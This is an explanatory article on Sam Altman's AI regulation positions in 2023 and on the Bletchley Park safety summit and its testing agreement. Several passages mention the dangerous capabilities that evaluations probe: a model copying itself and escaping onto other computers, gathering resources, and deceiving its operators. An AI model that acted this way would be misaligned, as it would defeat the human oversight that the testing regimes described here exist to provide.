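# Sam Altman at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit, November 2023

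## Altman's London visit and the Downing Street meeting, May and June 2023

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. On 1 and 2 November 2023 he attended the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. He and the heads of two rival companies had met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak on 24 May. Altman was then partway through a world tour and had just asked senators in Washington to regulate his industry.

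Altman ran the startup accelerator Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019 and co-founded OpenAI in 2015. A nonprofit governed OpenAI in 2023, though Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the company. Altman held no shares. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made him and the company famous within weeks. GPT-4, a stronger model, followed in March 2023, and that month thousands of people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling for a pause on anything more powerful. BusinessCloud reported that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern neural networks, left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Altman himself had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and a senator quoted the line to him in May.

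The summit used "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose models of the day and those about to follow them. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system about as capable as a person at most intellectual work, and OpenAI says it aims to build one. Superintelligence, a later stage, means a system far more capable than people. Reporters sometimes treated AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, but Altman's proposals depend on distinguishing them from each other and from the products OpenAI was already selling. An evaluation tests what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous.

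### What Altman asked for in Washington

On 16 May Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of current AI. Senator John Kennedy asked each of them for two or three rules they would impose. Altman's answer, in the transcript published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), was the most specific account of his position that spring. He wanted a new agency that would license any effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards based on dangerous-capability evaluations, which a model would have to pass before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Auditors independent of both the company and the agency would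 check the results.

Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on where the threshold for licensing should fall. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing power that goes into a model, though the threshold would have to move as algorithms improved. He preferred to define it by what a model could do. Asked for examples, he stressed that he was speaking off the cuff and named the ability to change a person's beliefs or behavior and the ability to help create new biological agents. He said small companies, researchers and open-source projects, which publish their models for anyone to use and modify, should be able to continue under lighter rules.

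When Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that anyone could license such a vast technology, Altman replied that he did not have current models in mind. He meant licensing to apply as the technology approached AGI, which he said might take a long time.

Altman told Senator Richard Durbin that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world, was a precedent for international regulation of AI. He admitted that the idea sounded naive but argued that it could work. Few companies can make the necessary chips, and the United States has power over them, so Washington could set standards that other countries would have to join. When Senator Lindsey Graham pressed him about China, Altman softened his position and said the controls needed global effect but not necessarily a world organization.

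Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. The witnesses disagreed about what kind of regulation was needed. Montgomery wanted the law to govern particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency, a position she described as very close to the European Union's draft AI Act. Marcus warned that the companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us," and he wanted AI to undergo a safety review before wide release, as new medicines do.

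Six days later Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published the international part of the argument. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) forecasts that within ten years AI systems could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. The three men argued that the leading developers would need to coordinate, either by joining a project set up by governments or by agreeing to cap the yearly growth in AI capability. They also proposed "something like an IAEA" with authority over any effort above a threshold of capability or computing power. This agency could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could start by adopting parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. Finally, they said that a technical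 method for making superintelligence safe was needed, and conceded that nobody had one.

They did not want this oversight applied to systems below the threshold, where they said licences and audits would be "burdensome". They wrote that existing systems carried risks comparable to those of other internet technologies. They also explained why they were building the technology at all. They expected enormous benefits, and they thought stopping it would require something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway.

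### The talk at University College London

Altman visited London on a tour that included Rio de Janeiro, Lagos, Toronto and several European capitals. On 24 May he spoke at University College London (UCL) in a 985-seat basement auditorium. The queue ran up several flights of stairs and most of the way down the block, according to Kahn's *Fortune* article *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance* (2023).

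On stage, Altman repeated his Washington position in looser language. He said the world should treat the biggest systems, which might give rise to superintelligence, at least "as seriously as we treat nuclear material", and that some global rules would probably be appropriate if anyone built such a system. He thought shutting down open-source development would be "a real shame", but acknowledged that users of open models could strip out the guardrails that companies like his could build against tailored disinformation. Chan (2023), covering the talk for the Associated Press, quoted him placing the right answer on regulation somewhere between the traditional European and British approach and the American one, and warning against overregulating before anyone knows what shape the technology will take.

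Altman also sounded less frightened of superintelligence than he once had. Kahn reported that Altman used to imagine one extremely capable system, which would be inherently very dangerous. Now he saw a path on which billions of copies of ever better tools help individual people, and superintelligence emerges from everything those people discover and make with the tools. This picture is more comfortable, but it doesn't quite fit the nuclear comparison, because an inspectorate can watch a few giant projects far more easily than billions of copies in daily use.

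Outside, half a dozen young men held signs and chanted. Alistair Stewart, a UCL graduate student who helped organize the protest, told Kahn that AI already threatened jobs and spread bias and misinformation, and might soon threaten human existence. His group wanted a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 until researchers had solved alignment, the problem of ensuring that very capable systems do not harm people. Stewart cited a survey in which 48 percent of AI experts saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly grave outcome. Another protester, the Oxford student Gideon Futerman, objected to the people making the decisions as much as to the decisions themselves, arguing that the future belonged to the public and that a few Silicon Valley multimillionaires should not be settling it.

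Altman came out afterwards and talked to them briefly. The only record of his reply is the account Futerman gave to *Time*, published in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023). Futerman plainly disagreed with the reply, so the account deserves some caution. According to Futerman, Altman said he understood their concerns but thought nobody could separate work on safety from work on capabilities. Altman also said that he did not think anyone could stop the development, that he had confidence in OpenAI's safety work, and that the company was not in a race.

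Most of this matches what he said elsewhere under his own name. He had told the Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI released models step by step so that society could learn their limits while the models were still weak, and that building something very powerful in secret and then releasing it all at once would not go well. The claim about the race is harder to believe. In his own post two days earlier, he had described a rapidly growing number of developers and proposed that they agree on a speed limit, which would be unnecessary if nobody were racing. He also did not directly answer Futerman's point about consent, although in the same post he had called for people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems and admitted that OpenAI did not yet know how to arrange this.

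### The threat to leave the European Union

On the sidelines of the UCL event, Altman told reporters that OpenAI would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, a remark that made headlines. The EU was still drafting the Act, the first broad law on AI anywhere, and Altman said OpenAI had many criticisms of the wording. His main complaint, Perrigo reported, concerned the "high risk" category. Under the draft, large models such as GPT-4 might be classed as high risk, and their makers would then have to meet additional safety requirements. OpenAI argued that a general-purpose model is not high-risk in itself. Altman said the company would try to comply, but that there were technical limits to what was possible.

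He told Reuters the same day that the current draft "would be over-regulating" but that he had heard it was going to be pulled back. According to the Reuters story, carried by Rappler, a further provision would require companies offering generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, to disclose any copyrighted material they had used to develop it.

Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible for digital policy, responded by accusing OpenAI of blackmail, the AP reported. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) quotes him telling Reuters that the rules protected citizens' security and well-being and "cannot be bargained". Coulter and Mukherjee (2023) noted that Altman had spent the week meeting leading politicians in France, Spain, Poland, Germany and Britain but had not visited Brussels. On Friday 26 May he posted on Twitter that it had been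 a very productive week of conversations and that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave. ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations* (2023) attributed the reversal to the backlash, which is a reasonable guess given the timing. Read literally, the tweet withdrew less than the headlines suggested, because OpenAI could have no plans to leave and still intend to go if it found that it could not comply.

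Altman could, in principle, coherently ask for a world authority over superintelligence while objecting to a European law on chatbots. Before the dispute started, he had proposed heavy rules for AI above a certain level of capability and light rules below it, both to Hirono on 16 May and in the post of 22 May. The EU's draft would have put heavy duties on models that he placed below that level. He accepted some rules for those models too, and had told the senators that some regulation of AI in elections would be wise and that people should know when they are talking to a machine.

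At the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked whether independent laboratories should test current models and publish scorecards, like nutrition labels on food. Altman called it a great idea and said independent audits were very important. Six days later he put his name to a post that listed audits among the burdens that models below the threshold should be spared. The two positions are consistent if he meant voluntary audits at the hearing and compulsory ones in the post, but he did not say so.

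One of the two abilities Altman offered Ossoff as a trigger for licensing was the power to change people's beliefs. In the same hearing, he had told Senator Josh Hawley that models' ability to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns, and that it mattered for an election only a year away. By his own example, the models that needed licensing might be close at hand. Yet he kept describing the strict regime as something for a later generation of systems, and every product OpenAI sold in 2023 stayed on the lightly regulated side of the threshold. His position may still have been sincere, but in 2023 it placed very little burden on OpenAI, whereas the European draft would have imposed one at once.

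### The meeting with Sunak

Altman also met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on 24 May. Kahn wrote that Altman was going on from UCL to dinner with Sunak. The government announced a meeting that day between Sunak and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic but did not mention a dinner, so the two reports may describe one occasion or two. The announcement names the companies but not the executives, but UKTN's *Rishi Sunak talks AI regulation with Sam Altman and other CEOs* reports that Altman attended. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Chloe Smith, the science and technology secretary, were also there.

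The four men's conversation is not public. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) is a joint statement, so the companies presumably accepted its wording, but most of it sets out Sunak's views. He called AI the defining technology of the time and said its success depended on having the right guardrails. He defended the flexible approach in his government's white paper on AI by arguing that regulation would have to keep pace with the technology. He also said that safety would increasingly be an international matter and that Britain was well placed to lead the discussion.

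According to the statement, the subjects discussed included risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", safety measures, possible routes to international cooperation, and voluntary actions that the companies were considering. The mention of existential threats stands out in a government document of that date, especially as the prime minister was also promoting AI as a source of growth. The statement does not specify who raised the subject or how seriously the participants took it, and it does not list the voluntary actions.

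The chief executives agreed to much less. They said they would work with the government so that its approach responded to the speed of innovation, and they joined Sunak in a general commitment to make sure society benefits from AI. They also agreed to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government team with an initial £100 million, which became the UK AI Safety Institute that November. The promise about the taskforce was not clearly about safety. It directly follows Sunak's ambitions for building up Britain's AI capability and improving public services, and the executives agreed to help "deliver this". A separate sentence describes the taskforce's safety role and does not mention the companies. None of the executives agreed to provide a model for testing, before or after release.

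### The promise of access

Sunak announced that commitment nineteen days later, when he opened London Tech Week on 12 June. He said that his government was working with the same three companies and that they had committed to give it "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The access would help build better evaluations and clarify the opportunities and risks, according to Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*. He described the taskforce's £100 million as more than any other government was dedicating to AI safety. He also announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety later in the year, comparing it to the UN climate conferences, and said he wanted the country to become the geographical home of global AI safety regulation.

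For OpenAI, this went well beyond the terms of 24 May. In Washington, Altman had described tests that a model must pass before release, with an agency able to revoke the developer's licence. Sunak was announcing a softer arrangement, with no legal force and no stated consequence if a model did badly.

Sunak's wording was also vague. "Early" access suggests seeing a model before the public does, but "priority" access could mean only being served first once it is on sale. Sunak did not say which companies had offered which kind of access, or how deep it would go. Testers might only be able to send a model questions through an interface, as paying customers do, or they might receive its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which allow much closer examination. A week after the speech, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023)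 reported that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

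## Altman at the summit and what he said in public around it

Before the summit, the British government asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas (UK government, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, 2023). OpenAI published its reply, *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023), on 26 October, six days before the summit began. In the section on security, the company said it distributed the weights of its most powerful models only to Microsoft. Everyone else used those models through an interface, which left the weights and source code under OpenAI's control. OpenAI did not promise in the reply to let a government test a model before release, although Sunak had announced "early or priority access" in June.

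### A policy still to be written

The main item in OpenAI's reply was the Preparedness Framework, a policy the company said it was still developing. It would set out how OpenAI tests models for dangerous capabilities, what protective steps it takes and who oversees the process. A new Preparedness team under Aleksander Madry would do the work. In its announcement of the team, OpenAI called what appears to be the same document a Risk-Informed Development Policy.

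The team was to track four kinds of catastrophic risk: persuasion tailored to individuals; cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and "autonomous replication and adaptation", which roughly means a model copying itself and keeping itself running without human help. Altman had raised all of these except cyberattacks with senators in May. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has only three tracked categories, and persuasion is no longer one of them.

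On testing, OpenAI mostly described what it had already done. It said it evaluated each major new model for safety, partly by red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful behavior out of a model. Red-teamers had asked both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines about weapons. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the model alone would not enable someone to acquire such a weapon, but that it could find obscure public information and explain it to a non-expert.

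Outside security experts found that GPT-4 could explain some software vulnerabilities if the code was short enough, but was poor at turning them into working attacks. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit with early access to the model, tested whether it could replicate itself and gather resources. Early versions failed, in experiments that OpenAI called preliminary. So OpenAI had let outsiders it picked itself look for dangerous capabilities before a release, months before any government asked to do so.

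In its reply, OpenAI did not say how bad a test result would have to be before it delayed a release or stopped training a model. A Deployment Safety Board it ran jointly with Microsoft had to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability, and had reviewed GPT-4 first. The board had no say over whether to train a model, and OpenAI warned that the board's role might change. The company also repeated a pledge to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by June 2023 to Superalignment, a team that aimed to work out how to control superintelligence within four years. Altman and his co-founders had conceded in May that nobody knew how to control it.

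The framework came out on 18 December, more than six weeks after the summit. It ran to 27 pages and graded models in a matrix of risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). Delegates at Bletchley could therefore discuss OpenAI's intentions but not its rules when they held a roundtable on the companies' policies on the first day. According to the roundtable's published summary, the companies were making significant progress, but their policies had to develop further within "months, not years" and could not replace standards set by governments.

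### Two days at Bletchley Park

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) puts attendance at about 150 people. The government's programme, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists an opening plenary, eight roundtables and a panel on the benefits of AI for the first day. Four roundtables covered the risks of misuse, unexpected leaps in capability, loss of control, and damage to society. The other four covered what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. That day the attending countries also announced the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks and cooperation to which the companies were not parties.

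On 2 November Sunak hosted a much smaller group. Kinnard (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, that China stayed away that day. The National described two sessions under the prime minister in its preview of the day. In the first, he would discuss the next five years with a few governments and international bodies. In the second, the heads of AI companies, academics and civil society groups would join to discuss state-backed testing of models before release. Meanwhile, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, met her foreign counterparts.

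Altman attended the summit. Perrigo (2023), reporting from Bletchley for *Time*, named him among the attendees in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, listed him with Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk among the technology leaders Sunak had secured.

It is harder to establish which sessions he attended. The list of confirmed attendees in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes OpenAI but no individuals. The summaries of the first day's roundtables in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) name the chairs but nobody from the companies. The evidence is better for Sunak's second session on 2 November. The National expected OpenAI's leader to attend, and the government announced afterwards that the chief executives of leading AI companies had met government representatives that day. Altman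 very probably took part, but neither source names him.

Some ideas from the closed sessions resemble Altman's. The Chair's Summary records that several participants suggested voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. It also records a suggestion that governments might, in certain circumstances, require models to pass through "gates", with developers having to prove a model safe before deploying it. Altman had asked the Senate for something similar in May. But the summary doesn't name who made these suggestions, and a minister or an academic could just as easily have made them.

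Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, gave the fullest account of what the companies said behind closed doors, though she did not name them. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* quotes her as saying that firms admitted they did not know exactly what their products were doing. She said their presentations on safety policy sounded very nice but were "a bit like school kids marking their own homework". She came away convinced that governments needed to regulate as fast as they could.

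The organizers kept reporters out of the roundtables, but some company heads came out to talk to them. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who then ran Inflection AI, a startup building large models, took part in a press conference. He opposed a pause on training the next generation of models and saw no evidence that models of GPT-4's size posed significant catastrophic harms. But he did not rule out a pause later. He said developers would build models 10, 100 and 1,000 times larger within three or four years, and the industry would have to consider a pause very seriously at some point in the next five years or so. The protesters outside the gate on the first day wanted an immediate pause. One of them, Gideon Futerman, had confronted Altman in London in May.

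Musk attracted the most attention. He said at the summit that it was not clear to him whether people could control something far more intelligent than themselves. After it closed, he talked with Sunak on stage at Lancaster House in London, and X, which he owns, streamed the conversation afterwards. They discussed off-switches for humanoid robots and a future without work. They took no questions from journalists, so Musk did not face much scrutiny either.

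Altman appears to have given no press conference at Bletchley. Neither Perrigo nor Kinnard quotes him. His public remarks that week come from a two-sentence written statement and a talk to students in Cambridge.

### Three chief executives on the AI Safety Institute

Altman's statement appeared on 2 November in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, a UK government press release announcing that Sunak's taskforce would become a permanent testing body. He wrote that the Institute was "poised to make important contributions" to the science of measuring and evaluating the risks of frontier systems. He called such work integral to OpenAI's mission of making AGI safe and beneficial, and said the company looked forward to working with the Institute.

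Altman's words, read literally, describe a science. He did not say who should run the tests or what should happen to a model that did badly, and he did not mention access to unreleased models. The government was much more specific elsewhere in the release. It said the Institute would test new frontier models before and after they were released, and that its first task was to set up the processes for this before the powerful models expected in 2024.

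In the same release, Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further than Altman by addressing who holds the power to check AI models. He said governments' ability to measure and monitor the models was critical to managing their risks, and he expected the Institute to promote "independent evaluations across the spectrum of risks". Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for governments, industry and civil society to develop robust safety tests together. He was excited about the launch but, unlike Altman and Amodei, did not say that his company would work with the Institute. Neither he nor Amodei mentioned access to unreleased models.

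These differences are small. Companies write such quotations to welcome something, usually with help from a press office, and leaving a point out of two sentences is weak evidence of reluctance, especially since Altman had argued for compulsory tests and outside auditors in May. But his statement contains no commitment to testing before release, so a reader looking for OpenAI's commitment has to rely on the government's account of the summit.

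### The Cambridge Union talk

Altman was more forthcoming at the Cambridge Union, the university's debating society, where he accepted the 2023 Hawking Fellowship on behalf of the OpenAI team. The talk probably took place on 1 November, the first day of the summit, so he may have missed part of that day at Bletchley. He took questions from students, and The Decoder's *Sam Altman on AGI* reports his main answers.

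One student asked whether AGI would come from making large language models bigger. These models, which include the ones behind ChatGPT, learn chiefly by predicting text. Altman thought OpenAI could and should push them a good deal further, but said, "I think we need another breakthrough." In his view, a system that could not discover new physics was not a superintelligence, and he doubted that training a model to imitate human writing would ever produce one that could. He said OpenAI's next quest was to find out what it had to add to a language model to make such a system.

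Two well-known skeptics took this as an admission. Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in May, paraphrased it as "Deep learning is hitting a wall". Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, took it to mean that making this kind of language model larger was giving diminishing returns.

Just over two years later, an AI system passed the physics test. In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reported that the model had proposed a formula for an interaction between gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Many physicists had thought the interaction could not occur. An internal OpenAI model then proved the formula, and the physicists who wrote the paper verified it. *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, called the result genuinely new and asked how far the method would generalize. Altman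 cited new results in theoretical physics in a speech in India that February, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026).

The wall Marcus predicted did not appear. Altman's forecast held up better, although how much better depends on what counts as a breakthrough. GPT-5.2 is still a language model, but from 2024 OpenAI and its competitors added a lot of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems and not just for imitating text. That is a fair answer to his question about what else a language model needed. He had also set discovery in physics as a minimum for superintelligence, so passing that test does not by itself make GPT-5.2 superintelligent. The timing matters more for his politics, because he wanted strict rules to wait for a later generation of systems. In Cambridge he said that reaching that generation required solving an open scientific problem,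 and the field got past at least part of it quickly.

Altman also took a question about open-source models, prompted by an interview that the AI researcher Andrew Ng had given on regulation. He called open source good and important, but disagreed that developers should "instantly open source every model". Few people hold that view. Jess Whittlestone, a summit delegate from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Perrigo that people in her discussions largely agreed on the need to get beyond a choice between open and closed. OpenAI's own practice was much stricter than Altman's wording, since it shared the weights of its strongest models only with Microsoft. The best argument for his caution came from the roundtable on leaps in capability. According to its summary, nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released.

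"Safety in theory is easy," Altman told the students. He said the hard part was building a system that is both safe and useful to hundreds of millions of people, and that developers could do that only "in contact with reality". OpenAI had made the same point in its reply to the British government, saying there were limits to what anyone could learn in a lab.

Van Huffelen had heard a version of this argument from companies at Bletchley and disliked it. As she described it, they wanted more time to test their models before regulation arrived, but they also wanted to sell them because only ordinary users could test them properly. "This doesn't give me a lot of comfort," she said. Her objection is strongest for the dangers on OpenAI's own list. A company can correct a chatbot that turns out to give rude or biased answers, but if the model helps someone make a biological weapon, finding out after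 release is too late. Altman's argument is good for ordinary faults, but it doesn't justify skipping tests for catastrophic ones before release. OpenAI's work on GPT-4 suggests that the company agreed.

He also told the students that the world might one day need a global AI regulator like the one for nuclear energy, as he had proposed in May.

### Regulation later

On 16 November, the day before OpenAI's board dismissed him, Altman spoke in San Francisco at a meeting of chief executives alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Laurene Powell Jobs, the moderator, asked how policymakers should balance regulating AI companies with adapting as the technology changes. *What Sam Altman said about AI at a CEO summit* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Altman called current tools "not that powerful" and said they did not need heavy regulation. He said that might change when a model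 could do the work of a whole company, then a whole country, then the whole world, at which point "maybe we do want some collective global supervision".

Others agreed with Altman about current models. The summit's roundtable on loss of control found that they posed no existential risk, and the roundtable on misuse found only that GPT-4 and its equivalents made attacks slightly easier for less sophisticated people. Suleyman had said much the same to the press. The disagreement was over how early to act. The misuse roundtable called for decisive action now, because more capable models would be available to more people, while Altman was content to wait for a threshold.

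Altman's threshold for strict rules had also changed since the spring. In May his examples of what should trigger licensing were dangerous abilities, but at APEC he measured power by economic output. A model might well help someone make a pathogen long before it could run a company, so the new threshold would bring in the strict rules later, perhaps much later. He was speaking on stage and may not have meant to revise anything, but he had also gone from asking senators for an agency to saying "maybe".

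Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, a research group, told Perrigo at Bletchley that there had been "complete industry capture of this conversation", and that rules written on the industry's terms would entrench its interests. Altman addressed similar concerns at APEC, saying he did not want regulators to go after startups or open-source models, or to give leaders like OpenAI the benefits of "regulatory capture", a phrase Marcus had used as a warning in May. He also said he did not want to seem to be telling policymakers to ignore present harms. He summed up his message as "Trust us, this is going to get really powerful and really scary", with regulation to come later, and called it a very difficult needle to thread.

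## The safety testing agreement of 2 November 2023

The British government published several accounts of the meeting of 2 November, and some describe the companies' promises more strongly than others.

The day before, twenty-eight countries and the European Union had agreed a different document, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The countries included the United States, India and China, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The countries warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They wrote that developers of such models have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. Their own agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the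 risks and make national policies to deal with them. No company was a party to the Declaration, and it does not require anyone to submit a model for testing.

The companies appear in a second document, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). It lists ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States), the EU, and ten companies (Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI). Press counts of the companies differed. The law firm Pinsent Masons, for example, listed nine, leaving out xAI, Elon Musk's startup.

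Eighteen countries that agreed the Declaration are missing from this statement, including India, Brazil, the Netherlands and China. None of the ten companies is Chinese. Rappler reported that China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, had signed the Declaration. Sandle, Coulter and colleagues wrote for Reuters that journalists asked Sunak why he had not invited China to discuss testing. He replied that it had been right to invite China to some parts of the summit, and that Britain engages with China where it can while protecting itself against risks.

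### What the participants agreed to

The published testing document is a chair's statement, in which the host reports what a meeting concluded. It carries no signatures, although Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* says governments signed it. At the start of the statement, the leaders and companies "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models. They then "acknowledged" several points.

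The best-known point is that the risks of new models should be "rigorously assessed before and after they are deployed", though that clause does not specify who should assess them. Under the next point, developers "have responsibility to devise and conduct safety testing" and to find technical means of reducing the risks. The firmest duty the document places on OpenAI is to run its own tests, which the company already did.

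Governments "recognise their increasing role" in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models. The evaluations should take place before and after release and focus on national security, the safety of the population and significant harm to society. But the governments accepted this role only for models "developed within their countries", and only as local law allows. Read literally, that makes the US government, not the British government, responsible for making sure that someone outside OpenAI tests its models. The next sentences preserve every government's responsibility to protect its citizens from models deployed on its territory, which gives Britain some standing but no right to test models.

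Governments also made most of the remaining undertakings, which are conditional. They "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in their own testing capability. They "will plan to collaborate" and to share results with other countries where a model will be deployed, if they can do so safely and appropriately. They will also plan to exchange staff, cooperate on research and work towards common methods, with shared standards to follow "in due course".

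Britain described its own role in plainer terms than the other parties used, and it alone undertook to do a definite thing by a definite date. It wrote that it "has launched" the AI Safety Institute, and that the Institute's first milestone "will be to build its evaluations process in time" for the next generation of models, including those due in 2024. The companies recognized, acknowledged and welcomed various points, and shared an ambition to put the outcomes into practice. The word "access" does not appear in the statement, although nobody outside a company can test an unreleased model without access to it.

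### The government's other accounts

In the Chair's Summary, the UK government described the same session more strongly, writing that countries and companies had agreed to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. Further down, it wrote that the companies "agreed that they would support" their next models undergoing "appropriate independent evaluation and testing". Independent testing need not involve a government. The Alignment Research Center, a private body, had tested GPT-4. In the strongest sentence, later still, Britain "welcomed commitments from companies in attendance" to work with the Institute to allow testing before deployment. The government did not name those companies or publish their commitments.

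In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called the outcome a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. He described it as a partnership based on "a series of principles", which is a fair description of the statement. He also welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, a UK government press release, called the agreement "historic".

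City AM's *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak* reports that the prime minister also said models would be monitored during training. The safety testing statement covers only the periods before and after deployment, and the Chair's Summary lists government tests during training among the ideas left for later. A week after the summit, the technology department told MPs about "a joint agreement for frontier AI models to be tested" in a written statement, the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Gill, at the Institute for Government, a British think tank, understood the agreement to mean that developers would submit their models to testing, but the safety testing statement contains no such undertaking.

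Sunak had staked a good deal on the summit, so he had good reason to describe the result generously. But British officials were in the room, and a department takes a risk if it tells Parliament about commitments that nobody made. The companies probably said more in the session than they were willing to have included in the formal statement.

### The Institute's remit

The AI Safety Institute, which would do the testing, grew out of Sunak's taskforce and kept its chair, Ian Hogarth. It took over the taskforce's safety research and evaluations, while the technology department kept the work on using AI in public services and building up British capability. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the institute's mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its three functions were to evaluate advanced systems, do safety research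 and pass information between companies, governments and the public. The government promised to keep funding it each year at the taskforce's 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, provided the institute still needed the money.

The paper also gives the government's reasons for wanting its own testers. Companies did most of the testing of the strongest models themselves, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also need secret knowledge, such as details of weapons, that only governments hold. The Institute planned to start with four areas:

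- abilities that could help criminals or attackers, for example in cybercrime or biology;
- effects on society, such as manipulation, bias and damage to democracy;
- how well a system's safeguards and security hold up under attack;
- abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving operators or self-copying.

The Institute was not a regulator and had no power to act on its findings, so a company could release a model despite a bad result. It would not declare any system safe, and it would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". The government defined its evaluations as a way to understand a system rather than a pass-or-fail test. Officials were still developing processes for companies to respond to the Institute's findings.

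The paper acknowledged that the Institute's work would depend on access to frontier systems. It said that companies had pledged "priority access" to the taskforce, without the word "early" that Sunak had used in June, and that officials "will seek" access for the Institute as well. The sentence remained after an update in January 2024. The wording is odd if OpenAI had already made a firm promise to the Institute, though perhaps officials meant only that they had yet to settle the details.

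### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI is on the statement's list, so it recognized that governments and developers should work together on testing, and it acknowledged the need for assessment before release. According to the Chair's Summary, "participating companies" also agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models, which would include OpenAI if the phrase means all ten. There is less evidence that OpenAI made commitments to the Institute. Those commitments came from unnamed companies, and Altman's own statement said only that OpenAI looked forward to working with the Institute. When the UK government announced the launch, it gave Google DeepMind as its example of a company agreeing to partner with the Institute.

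OpenAI later accepted that it had made commitments of some kind. Before the Paris summit of February 2025, it published *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), a progress report on voluntary commitments "set forth at the AI Summits in Bletchley and Seoul". The report does not quote any commitment from Bletchley, and OpenAI may have meant the safety policies it published before that summit. But the report includes OpenAI's work with the British and American institutes. The British institute, AISI, has also referred to "the testing agreement at Bletchley".

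OpenAI seems to have agreed in principle to outside testing of its next models before release, and it probably told the British government it would cooperate with the Institute. No published text commits it to hand over a particular model or to delay a release until testers have finished, so it could badly disappoint the government without breaking any written term.

The depth of access was as unclear as it had been in June. Perrigo noted that Sunak did not say whether governments would receive model weights, and Sunak's office did not immediately reply to *Time*'s questions. The Institute's founding paper warns that evaluators can underestimate a system's capabilities, and they are more likely to do so without the weights. No one said how long before release the testers would get a model, so they could receive it three months ahead or only a few days ahead under the agreement.

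Perrigo also asked what the agreement added to the three companies' June promise, but Sunak did not say. The November statement brought in seven more companies and nine more countries, and it clearly covered testing both before and after release. The change was small for OpenAI in particular. Sunak's phrase about deepening access suggests that there was something extra, which he did not specify.

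### Ideas left for later summits

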